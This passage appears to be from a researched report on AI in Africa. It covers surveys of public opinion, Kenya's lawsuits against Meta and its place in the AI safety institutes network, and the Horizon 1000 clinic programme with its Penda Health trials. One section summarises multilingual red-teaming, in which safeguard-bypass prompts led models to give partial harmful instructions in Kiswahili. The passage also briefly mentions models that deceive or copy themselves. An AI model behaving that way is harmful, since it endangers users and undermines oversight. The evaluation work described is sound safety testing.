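The South African interviewers visited all nine provinces and let people answer in the official language they preferred. Of the people they interviewed, 37% had never heard of AI, and another 36% had heard of it but knew very little. Most of what people knew came from social media, and only 4% had learned about AI through formal education.

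Nearly 47% still thought AI's effect on society was largely positive, while 40% leaned neither way. Only 27% knew more than a little about AI. If all these figures describe the whole sample, at least a fifth of South Africans approved of AI despite knowing little about it or never having heard of it. Opinions based on so little knowledge might change after a bad scandal or the arrival of a really useful app.

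Awareness of AI is low in Kenya too. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed adults face to face in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in early 2025. Only 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about AI.

Pew returned to the subject in 2026 with a survey of 37 countries, which Lippert (2026) presents in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) gives the figures. In the median country, 46% of people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years and 9% expected it to create more. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected job growth (27%) than job loss (26%). That gap is too small to mean much, and it is more interesting that 47% of Nigerians chose neither.

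In many of the middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less educated people were unsure. Pessimism about jobs could therefore grow in African countries as more people learn about AI, even if the technology doesn't change.

### What worries people about AI

In a survey, South Africans said they feared that machines would replace or devalue them and that scammers would target them. They also wanted limits on AI systems that care for people without supervision, and they worried about children seeing harmful content on social media. Two of the researchers behind the survey told The Conversation that people were less concerned about technology taking over than about how to use it or whether they could access it.

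That is the most direct evidence here that immediate harms matter more to an African public than loss of control. But it comes from one country, and the article appeared almost a year before Coxon's resignation. All the surveys in this section predate the resignation, so they can't show whether the publicity changed African opinion.

The young people whom Restless Development and its partners surveyed also complained mainly about access. In every African country in the survey except Nigeria, more than half said the high cost of data limited their use of AI. Nearly 80% of all participants expected AI to improve education, and half expected better work and economic opportunities within five years. In each country, between 32% and 50% worried about its effect on their future income.

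People who used AI daily worried more than those who didn't, according to Stuff. Their biggest concerns were who owns their data and how much power AI companies have. They also worried more about AI's environmental impact and the welfare of the people who work on it. Mental health was the only subject that worried non-users slightly more.

Other complaints were about language and learning. A student in Zimbabwe said that developers train AI tools on major world languages rather than on Shona, which about 14 million people speak. A 21-year-old in rural Uganda thought AI was slowly making people stupid.

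The participants overwhelmingly wanted governments, rather than technology companies, to set the rules on AI and privacy. Most saw AI safety as more a governance problem than an engineering one. Campaigners for either agenda could cite this result, since auditing a credit-scoring system and negotiating a treaty on frontier AI are both work for governments.

Public First found a similar concern about data. More than three-quarters of its respondents thought it important to keep their data in their own country, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. They trusted models from their own country most. But most of those who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so distrust alone probably won't reduce dependence on foreign companies.

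Many Africans seem to think AI could help meet the needs that Tony Elumelu wanted to put ahead of it. The South Africans hoped it would improve health care and create jobs. Such hopes would make it easier for a government to win support for spending on AI in a clinic or school than on a laboratory that tests frontier models. They would also make it easier for the government to buy the clinic's software without checking it.

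### Whom the surveys reach

Two-thirds of the participants in the youth AI survey said they used AI every day, far above Bengio and colleagues' estimate of adoption across much of Africa. The survey is therefore best read as a study of young people already interested in AI. It is also small, averaging fewer than 200 participants per country.

Online recruitment causes a similar problem. In a 2025 survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of Nigeria and South Africa. It recruited them from panels of people who had signed up to take surveys and through "river sampling", which means inviting people while they are browsing the internet. Both methods over-represent educated people in cities and miss anyone who is offline.

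Surveys of internet users can make a whole country look keener on AI than it is. News Express reports that 77% of Nigerian internet users and 73% of Ghanaian ones are excited about AI, and that Nigeria's figure is the highest in the world. It also cites a survey in which 92% of respondents in both countries called AI tools important in their daily lives. That figure is unlikely to hold for whole populations, which include many people without electricity.

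Education alone doesn't explain the enthusiasm. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* also reports more trust in AI in emerging economies than in advanced ones, with Nigeria and Egypt among the clearest cases. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. This adjustment can't show what people who weren't interviewed think, but it makes a real difference in attitudes more likely.

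People in emerging economies were also more likely to think existing regulation and safeguards were adequate. This is concerning in Africa, because CNTI found no AI legislation in the sub-Saharan countries that had adopted AI strategies. If governments wait for public demand before regulating AI, regulation might take a long time.

An earlier poll found people much more pessimistic about AI. In 2021 the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, asked 125,000 people in 121 countries whether AI would "mostly help" or "mostly harm" people over the next two decades. African Business reports that Eastern Africa was the only region where more than half expected harm, with clear majorities in Tanzania, Kenya and Uganda. However, Tanzania was one of the two most positive countries in the 2026 youth survey.

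Some Tanzanians may have changed their minds once they had tried ChatGPT, but nobody can tell how much opinion moved, because the earlier poll covered a much broader public and the later one mostly young users. The foundation thought that limited internet access might explain the 2021 fears. African Business adds that the way AI's own supporters describe it may have frightened people, and quotes a joke by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI will probably end the world.

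### Fear of losing control

Public First's survey is the best sign that non-specialists also fear advanced AI. Slightly more than a third of respondents put the development of AI among the things that would concern them most over the coming five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Loss of human control was among the most common worries, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

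These results pool all fifteen countries, which limits what we can learn from them about Africa. If Public First polled about the same number of people in each country, Nigerians and South Africans made up roughly 13% of the sample. The overall figure could then be a third even if no one in either country had ranked AI among their concerns, as long as about 39% of everyone else had. GZERO Media reports that rich countries were generally the most pessimistic, and that Nigeria had the highest net share of people who expected AI to benefit society.

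Public First's ranking doesn't measure what people would give up to reduce the danger from AI, which is the useful thing to know when setting an African government's budget. Someone can fear an AI takeover and still expect the technology to do more good than harm, or list AI among several top concerns without wanting the government to deal with it first.

In eight interviews for TechCabal, Adoyi came closer to the subject of extinction by asking whether AI could "eventually become a threat to humanity". Eight interviews can show different ways of reasoning about this, but not how common each one is. The question was also about possibility rather than likelihood, so someone could answer yes while thinking the chance is tiny and wanting all available money to go to malaria.

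Pollsters could measure the trade-off by asking people to divide a fixed sum between clinics, protection from AI scams and preventing an AI catastrophe. If they told half the respondents that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and the other half that it is 10%, comparing the two groups would show whether the probability changes how people divide the money.

Even this would be hard to do well. In South Africa, interviewers would first have to explain AI to more than a third of the people they met, and the explanation would probably influence the answers. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, just five headlines raised Americans' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe.

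### How the experts differ

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* found rather different worries among specialists. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, the specialists rated the likely severity of 24 AI risks over the next five years.

The five risks the experts considered most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. "Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that can deceive people, help develop weapons or spread copies of themselves, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident. The experts gave this risk a 21.5% chance of reaching the study's threshold for catastrophe. Financial losses alone could meet that threshold.

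Jobs are not in the experts' top five, but inequality and unemployment is one of five risks they thought more than 10% likely to become catastrophic even after practical precautions. On this point, their views are closer to those of African respondents than their ranking suggests.

The panel included Samuel Segun, lead author of the African safety agenda. The study reports its results in aggregate, so its ranking doesn't show whether African experts answered differently from the rest. The experts were comparing AI risks with one another, whereas the young people in the African Youth Survey were considering everything their countries lack. A specialist could consistently rank dangerous capabilities first among AI risks and jobs first among their country's needs.

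## Kenya: data workers, elections and a seat among the safety institutes

Kenya has direct experience of both agendas. People in Nairobi have spent years reviewing violent posts for Facebook and labelling video to train AI, and many of them are suing over how the companies treated them. Kenya is also the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. This makes it a good place to check whether work on advanced AI in Africa takes staff or attention away from present harms.

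### Three lawsuits against Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, hired the American outsourcing firm Sama to run its first content moderation centre in sub-Saharan Africa. Moderators look at violent or hateful posts and decide whether to remove them. Daniel Motaung, a South African who did this work in Nairobi, sued both companies in May 2022. His allegations included human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and poor mental health support (Nothias, 2026).

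More than 200 people lost their jobs when the centre closed in 2023, which left many of them without work permits. A much larger group of moderators sued that March for unfair dismissal. They say Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Nothias says Meta decided to close the centre, but DW's *Kenya* reports that Sama withdrew, citing economic reasons.

The third case is about Facebook's effects in Ethiopia. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes the killing of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor. In 2021, viral Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to a rebel party. Three weeks after the first post, men followed him home from his university and shot him dead. His son and two other petitioners allege that Meta's algorithms amplified such posts during the Tigray war. This is the case most directly about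 AI, because those algorithms determine which posts people see.

| Who is suing | Filed | Main complaint | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung | May 2022 | Working conditions and union busting | April 2026: the judge refused Sama's request to dismiss his amended petition |
| More than 180 former moderators | March 2023 | Unfair dismissal and a hiring ban | April 2026: the judge called witnesses for Meta and Sama |
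| Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute | December 2022 | Amplifying hatred in Ethiopia | November 2026: hearing due on whether to admit new evidence |

Meta has argued in all three cases that the courts have no power over it because it has no registered company in Kenya, and the courts have rejected the argument each time. In 2023 a judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts on Facebook's own software. The court also ordered medical and psychological care for them. Mediation then failed, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of "buying time".

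Progress since then has been slow. A judge was due to rule in the two labour cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the ruling, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). In April the court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to face questions about her sworn statement that the company had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) quotes Mutemi saying this "finally opens the door" to a full hearing. The order came almost four years after Motaung filed. It was a procedural win and did not decide whether the companies had mistreated anyone.

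The sums at stake are uncertain too. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, about 185 moderators want $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million each. Nothias instead gives 1.6 billion as the size of the fund that the petitioners in the Ethiopian case want for victims of online hatred, which seems more plausible. Another 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

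### The smart-glasses workers

Sama's Nairobi staff also label data for AI. In February 2026, some of them told Swedish newspapers that they had been watching video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, including footage of people having sex and using the toilet. Their labels helped train Meta's AI. Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed on 31 March that the office had opened an investigation on its own initiative (HapaKenya, 2026).

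Meta then ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April Sama told 1,108 employees, most of whom worked on that contract, that it would lay them off, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. They had six days' notice. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) suggests the workers lost their jobs because they spoke out. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish why Meta ended the contract.

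Whatever Meta's reasons, the layoffs show a government what it could lose by pressing a foreign client hard. Gathimba thinks Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has effectively taken Meta's side. In *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*, Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) report that the dispute over Sama came to the president's attention. They also say that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are strengthening their presence inside Kenyan state institutions without citizens being told.

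### Altered audio in 2022 and the 2027 election

During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions, according to Iluobe and Selvan. The charge is serious because more than a thousand people died in violence after the country's 2007 vote.

The episode is rather thin evidence about AI, though. Kenyans voted in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and anyone can doctor a recording with ordinary editing software. Iluobe and Selvan cover the episode in one sentence and don't estimate how many people heard the clips. The bots and clips matter more as a sign that somebody was willing to use them when they were harder to make.

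Kenya's next general election is due in August 2027. At a February 2026 panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Jonathan Shock, who directs the AI initiative at the University of Cape Town, said that one person can now build an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, to run a whole disinformation campaign. He also said that disinformation campaigns around African elections often target women in politics. A government that deals with disinformation by asking a few large platforms to remove posts would struggle against many individuals running their own campaigns.

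### How Kenya joined the network

Kenya was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, led Kenya's delegation.

Kenya probably won its seat more through diplomacy than through technical research. InterMEDIA presents the seat as the work of Thigo, an envoy with a mandate to represent Kenya "in spaces where most African nations have no seat". He had joined the UN's 39-member advisory body on AI a year earlier.

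Thigo's reasons at the launch were about cooperation and growth. He said the network would share knowledge and "avoid fragmented governance that could hold back innovation", according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Kenya News Agency quotes him as hoping that shared approaches to safety would make the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations". He didn't mention extinction in either statement.

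In an interview with Ula Rutkowska of Apolitical, a company that trains public servants, he said his team joined to explain what safety, security and inclusivity mean in Kenya's context. It starts with inclusivity and trust, he said, and then looks at safety and security.

Members test models together and try to agree on good testing methods. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, which covers choosing tests, comparing results and drawing out a model's full abilities.

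AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists three follow-up articles by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes. The French article covers what evaluators should prioritise when they lack time, computing power and expertise. Kenya's team could presumably have contributed a lot on that subject.

It isn't clear whether Kenya has a safety institute of its own. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) refer to a Kenyan AI Safety Institute with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public record of dedicated computing power. Without its own equipment to run tests, it would be at most a partial institute. The reports on the joint tests use a looser description that also covers "government mandated offices", and Thigo refers only to his team.

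### What Kenya did in the joint tests

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two models in ten languages that Singapore led in February 2025. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes, breaches of privacy or theft of intellectual property, and others were attempts to get around the models' safeguards. A third model judged the answers, and speakers of each language then checked its judgments.

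Kenya's team checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In Kiswahili, as in several other languages, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. They also produced more gibberish in Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu than in better-resourced languages. Still, the safeguard results in every language were within roughly 10–15% of those in English.

Kenya did more in the next exercise, in July 2025, which tested AI agents. Its researchers built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and helped analyse cybersecurity. Singapore again ran the main tests, while France and South Korea ran their own variations, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

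That last result matters for the 2027 election. If a model is poor at judging whether a Kiswahili answer is harmful, a similar model may also be poor at spotting Kiswahili disinformation. Election officials who buy an AI filter for disinformation should have Kiswahili speakers check its work before they rely on it.

Adan and colleagues criticise the way the network divides this work. They classify Kenya's part in both exercises as "extractive collaboration", in which Africans contribute labour, data or some of the design while outsiders control the equipment and the rules. Of the four members that contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise without leading it, only Kenya has no record of running a model.

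The label seems a bit harsh. Canada is rich and has no record of running models in the joint exercises either, and Adan and colleagues accept that each country may have chosen its role. Their study relies on published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. But they are right that Kenya can't decide for itself what counts as a danger and test for it if it has to wait for Singapore to run the test.

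More computing power would solve only part of this. Both models in the language test were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so Kenya could repeat that work fairly cheaply. One medical study in Adan and colleagues' sample, which used scans from five African countries, ran on a single consumer graphics card. The most capable models are harder to examine because their developers decide who gets access and on what terms.

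Kenya has used its seat in the network mostly to raise immediate harms, although the network is often associated with catastrophic risk. Fraud, phishing and bad answers in Kiswahili are consumer protection problems that affect people who use AI now. Neither exercise was designed to test whether a model could escape human control.

### Thigo on existential risk

This fits what Thigo (spelled "Tigo" in the transcript) said at the February 2026 panel. He dismissed "the chances of an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa" and said Africans should redefine existential risk for themselves. He sees the real dangers as threats to democracy and social harmony. He also said that AI built without African knowledge and cultures could amount to "almost a civilization extinction story".

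Thigo thinks a few scientists should study AI systems that escape control. He called that work important, although he put the chance of such a disaster at nil. Shock, who was more cautious, called loss of control extremely important to study but wanted people to deal with what is already happening.

The remark about the nuclear button doesn't address the worry about extinction. No African country has nuclear weapons, but a catastrophe that began on another continent could still kill Kenyans. Thigo may be right that the chance is tiny, but that chance depends little on where the button is.

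His broader use of "existential" has some support in Kenya. Orembo, who is helping to draft the country's AI policy, also applies the word to everyday failures such as unfair credit scoring, because of their "slow violence". This makes it easier to demand urgent action on them, but an official who hears the same word for a rejected loan and for human extinction will find it harder to decide how much to spend on either.

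Thigo said that African countries have some AI strategies but not necessarily policies, and that many of his public-sector colleagues think AI just means ChatGPT. Safety is so remote to them, he said, that "they're not even thinking about it".

### The strategy, the policy and the sandbox

Kenya has a national AI strategy for 2025–2030. Thiga (2026) writes in *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* that the strategy aims to turn Kenya from a consumer of AI into a net exporter of home-grown products. It is mainly a plan for development, like the other African strategies that Iluobe and Selvan read.

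They credit it with identifying labour displacement as a problem, along with platform power and data colonialism. Data colonialism means that foreign companies take a country's data and keep most of the value. Thigo makes much the same complaint when he warns of "digital neocolonialism". Companies can also send other people's most private data to Kenya for cheap labelling, as they did with the smart-glasses workers.

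Labour displacement, in which workers lose jobs to machines, is a different problem from the one the moderators are suing over. Motaung complains about what the job was like. Retraining and other measures against displacement would do little for people who develop trauma while doing work that AI companies still need humans to do.

Kenya's strategy, like the others, largely omits advanced AI. A small part of the data-centre spending in the country's $1 billion AI budget could pay for the computing power the safety team seems to lack.

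Kenya was still preparing a national AI policy in September 2026. Kimaiyo (2026), in *Kenya moves towards AI policy*, reports that policymakers and researchers met at Daystar University that month and heard the main findings of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some people who discuss AI policy in Kenya have therefore heard the evidence on loss of control as well as on present harms, though it is unclear whether it will influence the policy. The meeting took place eleven months before the election, which leaves little time to turn a new policy into binding rules on deepfakes.

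The Communications Authority, which regulates telecoms and broadcasting, has set up a regulatory sandbox to supervise new AI applications. In a typical sandbox, a company tests a product on a limited number of customers while the regulator watches. The regulator can catch problems early, such as a lending app that turns down market traders because they have no payslips.

Sandboxes usually cover only products whose makers apply to join, so they would be unlikely to cover Facebook's ranking algorithm or the working conditions at an outsourcing firm. Observing a lending app in a sandbox also wouldn't show whether the model behind it could help to make a weapon. Orembo calls the sandbox and the network seat encouraging first steps, but says Kenya still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier systems independently.

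### Whether the seat took anything from other work

It is hard to blame the network for the moderators' long wait, because Motaung sued two and a half years before Kenya joined, and the Court of Appeal let the labour cases proceed two months before. More obvious causes of the delay include Meta's challenges to the courts' jurisdiction, the failed mediation and the postponed rulings. The data protection commissioner opened the smart-glasses investigation sixteen months after Kenya took its seat, so membership clearly didn't prevent new work on present harms.

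Different offices have also handled most of this work. Judges are hearing the lawsuits, which private lawyers brought with help from Foxglove, a British non-profit. The data protection commissioner is investigating the glasses, the Communications Authority runs the sandbox, and Thigo's team represents Kenya in the network. A labour judge can decide whether Sama dismissed people unfairly without an expert on frontier models.

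Staff time is harder to judge. Someone who spent weeks building phishing tasks for the network could have spent them auditing lending apps or training election officials. Adan and colleagues recorded what each country did in the exercises, but not staff hours or salaries, so their study can't show what Kenya gave up. The work may also have made up for some of the time it took, because people who have built fake impersonation scams should be better at recognising real ones in 2027.

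The wish for investment and jobs is a more likely cause of neglect. Thigo told Rutkowska about a flood-warning project with Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and about an AI service that sends dairy farmers advice over Meta's WhatsApp. These projects give the government another reason to stay on good terms with Meta, though they may well be good for Kenya and don't prove that anyone in government has tried to protect the company in court.

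In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, which campaigns for accountability in Africa's technology industry, called for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). The proposal would test the government's priorities. Labour officials could write most of those rules without taking AI specialists away from Thigo's team.

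## OpenAI and the Gates Foundation in African clinics

Kenya's government courts AI companies for the jobs they bring. In health care, AI appeals to countries short of doctors and nurses because it might do some of their work. On 20 January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon 1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa and their surrounding communities by 2028. It starts in Rwanda, and HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) lists Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries.

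### Who pays and who answers for mistakes

Fortune (2026) describes the $50 million as a joint commitment of funding, technology and technical support. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) doesn't state each partner's share or how much of the total is cash. A clinic can spend cash on whatever it needs most, but can use free access to OpenAI's models only for AI.

OpenAI expects the tools to help health workers follow complicated guidelines and spend less time on paperwork. Nairametrics (2026) reports that they are also meant to help with diagnosis and patient records, and that the foundation wants AI to support health workers rather than replace them. OpenAI also says many people already ask AI about their own health. A tool for patients would be riskier than one for nurses, because nobody with medical training would read its answers first.

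OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify who is responsible when a tool gives bad advice. In a Kenyan trial of a similar tool, clinicians kept full responsibility and patients never saw the software, according to ReachMD. If Horizon 1000 works the same way, nurses will be responsible for the output of software they didn't choose and can't inspect. Holding them responsible may be acceptable for advice they are trained to judge, but it would be unfair for a translation into a language they can't read.

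Bill Gates toured Rwandan health projects in July 2026, and allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) put Horizon 1000 first among his foundation's projects there. But neither partner seems to have published a count of the clinics using the tools, so outsiders can't tell whether the programme is on course.

According to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026), Gates argued during the visit that Africa should get AI early, because waiting until richer countries had benefited would deepen health inequalities. This is a good argument for a tool that works, but if nobody knows yet whether it works, an early rollout tests it on the first patients who get it.

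### What $50,000 could buy

Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, according to Ireri and colleagues. If the programme chose its 1,000 clinics at random, about 600 would lack it. If it chose only clinics with reliable power, the help would go to better-equipped clinics, and good results there wouldn't show what the tools can do in clinics without it.

The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the World Health Organization's threshold of 4.45 for universal health coverage. OpenAI puts the shortfall at roughly 5.6 million health workers.

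Split equally, the $50 million is $50,000 per clinic, or about $17,000 a year for three years. If a nurse cost $5,000 a year to employ (a round number for illustration), $50,000 would pay for three nurses for just over three years. The same amount would buy nearly 13,000 bednets at the price implied by Coefficient Giving's grant for nets in Nigeria. At $5,000 per life saved, the figure used earlier for the best health programmes, it would save ten lives, and the full $50 million would save 10,000.

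Rwanda's primary care also depends on 58,000 community health workers, who visit people at home (allAfrica's *Bill Gates Tours Rwamagana Projects Expanding Access to Healthcare* (2026)). Split equally among them, $50 million would come to about $860 each. If much of OpenAI's contribution is technology rather than cash, all these comparisons overstate what the programme displaces.

Running the model is cheap, at about four cents per patient in the Kenyan trial. The clinics in that trial belong to Penda Health, a Nairobi company whose 16 clinics handle more than 1,000 visits a day, or roughly 23,000 a year each. A clinic that busy would spend about $900 a year on the model, so over three years the model would take up about 5% of its $50,000.

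The other 95% could pay for computers, batteries, internet connections, records software and training, most of which would be useful even if the AI were not. If the partners instead gave each clinic $50,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, a Penda clinic would take about 55 years to use them up at the trial's prices.

Penda's history suggests that a cheaper alternative to AI might provide much of the benefit. In 2019 and 2020 it added simple decision trees to its electronic records, which reminded clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Within a year, the reminders and other efforts to improve quality had raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Penda turned to AI because the reminders covered few conditions and left many mistakes in diagnosis. But a clinic that still keeps its records on paper might gain more from electronic records with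 simple reminders than from AI.

### The studies at Penda Health

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs in the background while a clinician types patient notes. When the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to a language model along with Kenyan guidelines. A green light means the model found no problem, and a yellow one comes with advice that the clinician can ignore. If the alert is red, the clinician must read it before continuing the visit, but still makes the decision.

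*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where about half the clinicians had AI Consult. Independent doctors reviewed the records for mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also triggered fewer red alerts as the study went on, which suggests that they were learning from the tool rather than relying on it.

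When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All but one of the study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. Because the reviewers judged written records, a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and counted how many suffered treatment failure within 14 days.

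| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |
| Median length of consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group, but the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the comparison group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23%. The plausible range runs from a 45% cut to an 8% increase, so the tool may have made no difference.

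Reviewers who read the notes from 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. But clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly or at diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition, and neither study found a significant improvement in the health of Penda's patients. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites research in Kenya as showing improved outcomes from this kind of AI support, which is too strong a claim for these patients.

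The tool may still help. About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement, and epocrates reports that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest gain. If the trial's best estimate is right, AI Consult prevents about five failures per 1,000 patients, at a cost of only $8 in model use per failure prevented.

Averages can also hide a few patients who benefit a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri would have missed a child's heart defect without the tool. Njeri sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. The same alert might have achieved very little in a district with no specialist. The UN panel found that health AI brings measurable benefits where referral, follow-up care and enough clinical staff are already in place.

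Consultations took about 11 minutes with or without AI Consult, so the tool didn't let clinicians see more patients. Horizon 1000's tools may save more time on paperwork, but software like AI Consult improves the work of existing staff without making up for the two-thirds of staff who are missing.

### When antibiotics became insecticide

The best-known medical failure in this debate is a mistranslation. In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate 500 English medical sentences into Amharic and into Tigrinya. Two native speakers and a doctor who speaks both languages checked the results. In Tigrinya, Google Translate consistently translated "antibiotics" as "insecticide". One translated note to a patient said they had received insecticide through a drip and would go home with more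 to take by mouth.

Other mistakes were less absurd and probably more dangerous. One Amharic translation dropped the word "amoxicillin" but kept the dose. An instruction to put no weight on an injured limb became an instruction to put weight on it. In a warning to call the doctor above a limit of 5 pounds, the limit became 5 kilograms, more than twice as much.

Nigatu and colleagues chose sentences to show a wide range of errors, so ordinary text would probably contain fewer. They also tested Google Translate, not a Horizon 1000 tool. Tigrinya is spoken mainly in Eritrea and Ethiopia, which aren't among the programme's first four countries. But newer models still make such mistakes, including in a language of Nigeria, which is one of the four. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) gives an example from Nigerian Fulfulde in which Google's Gemini turned a question about shortness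 of breath into "Is it okay if your breath runs out?"

Suppose 1,000 clinics used the same system to translate patients' take-home instructions, and it made the insecticide mistake in a local language. A clinician would type in English that a patient should take antibiotics for seven days, and the patient would get a slip with "insecticide" in place of "antibiotics". Most people wouldn't drink insecticide, but some might throw the pills away or stop trusting the clinic.

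A patient who comes back still ill then looks like someone whose antibiotics have failed, and the clinician might prescribe a stronger drug. The clinic's record has the correct English, so a reviewer checking it would find nothing wrong. A nurse who reads the local language would spot the word "insecticide" at once but be less likely to notice a missing "not".

A fault in shared software affects every clinic that uses it, whereas a careless clinician endangers only their own patients. If 1,000 clinics each saw 50 patients a day and the fault affected one patient in fifty, it would affect 1,000 people a day. If one in 1,000 of them died as a result, there would be one death a day. At that rate, it would take years to reach the thousands of deaths that Ireri and colleagues require for a severe AI risk, and the toll would be nowhere near extinction. It would still be a scandal, and a health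 ministry could prevent it fairly cheaply.

### What the clinic money competes with

No part of Horizon 1000 is meant to prevent human extinction, so Naudé's complaint about longtermism doesn't apply to it. A health official who thinks the $50 million should have gone to nurses or bednets is objecting to AI adoption. The Gates Foundation exists to reduce disease and poverty, so its share of the money could well have gone to ordinary health care. OpenAI's share probably couldn't have, because the company gains future customers from a programme like this but not from bednets.

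The programme's timing makes the choice harder. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, points out that it came roughly a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID. Clinics that have lost American money for staff or drugs may now be offered software. The Gates Foundation didn't cause that loss and isn't obliged to support clinics the way USAID did. But its plans for AI go well beyond this programme, and its chief executive told Bishop that he expected its $1 billion commitment to grow.

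Elumelu's demand for electricity before AI is practical, because a clinic can't run AI Consult in a power cut. The objection applies less to Penda, which has used cloud-based records since 2017. A ministry should probably ask each clinic what it lacks, and accept AI only in those that have enough power and staff.

The claim that enthusiasm for AI crowds out safety work is harder to test, because the partners haven't published a safety budget. Nigatu and colleagues needed only three people to check 1,000 translations, so $500,000, or 1% of the $50 million, should cover a serious test of every major language in the first four countries, and cost would not be a good reason to skip one.

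### Checks for small and large failures

Some precautions would protect patients against both a single bad instruction and a failure in hundreds of clinics at once.

| Check | Everyday error | Large failure |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers and a doctor test translations before launch | Yes, for the phrases they test | Yes, if the fault would repeat in every clinic |
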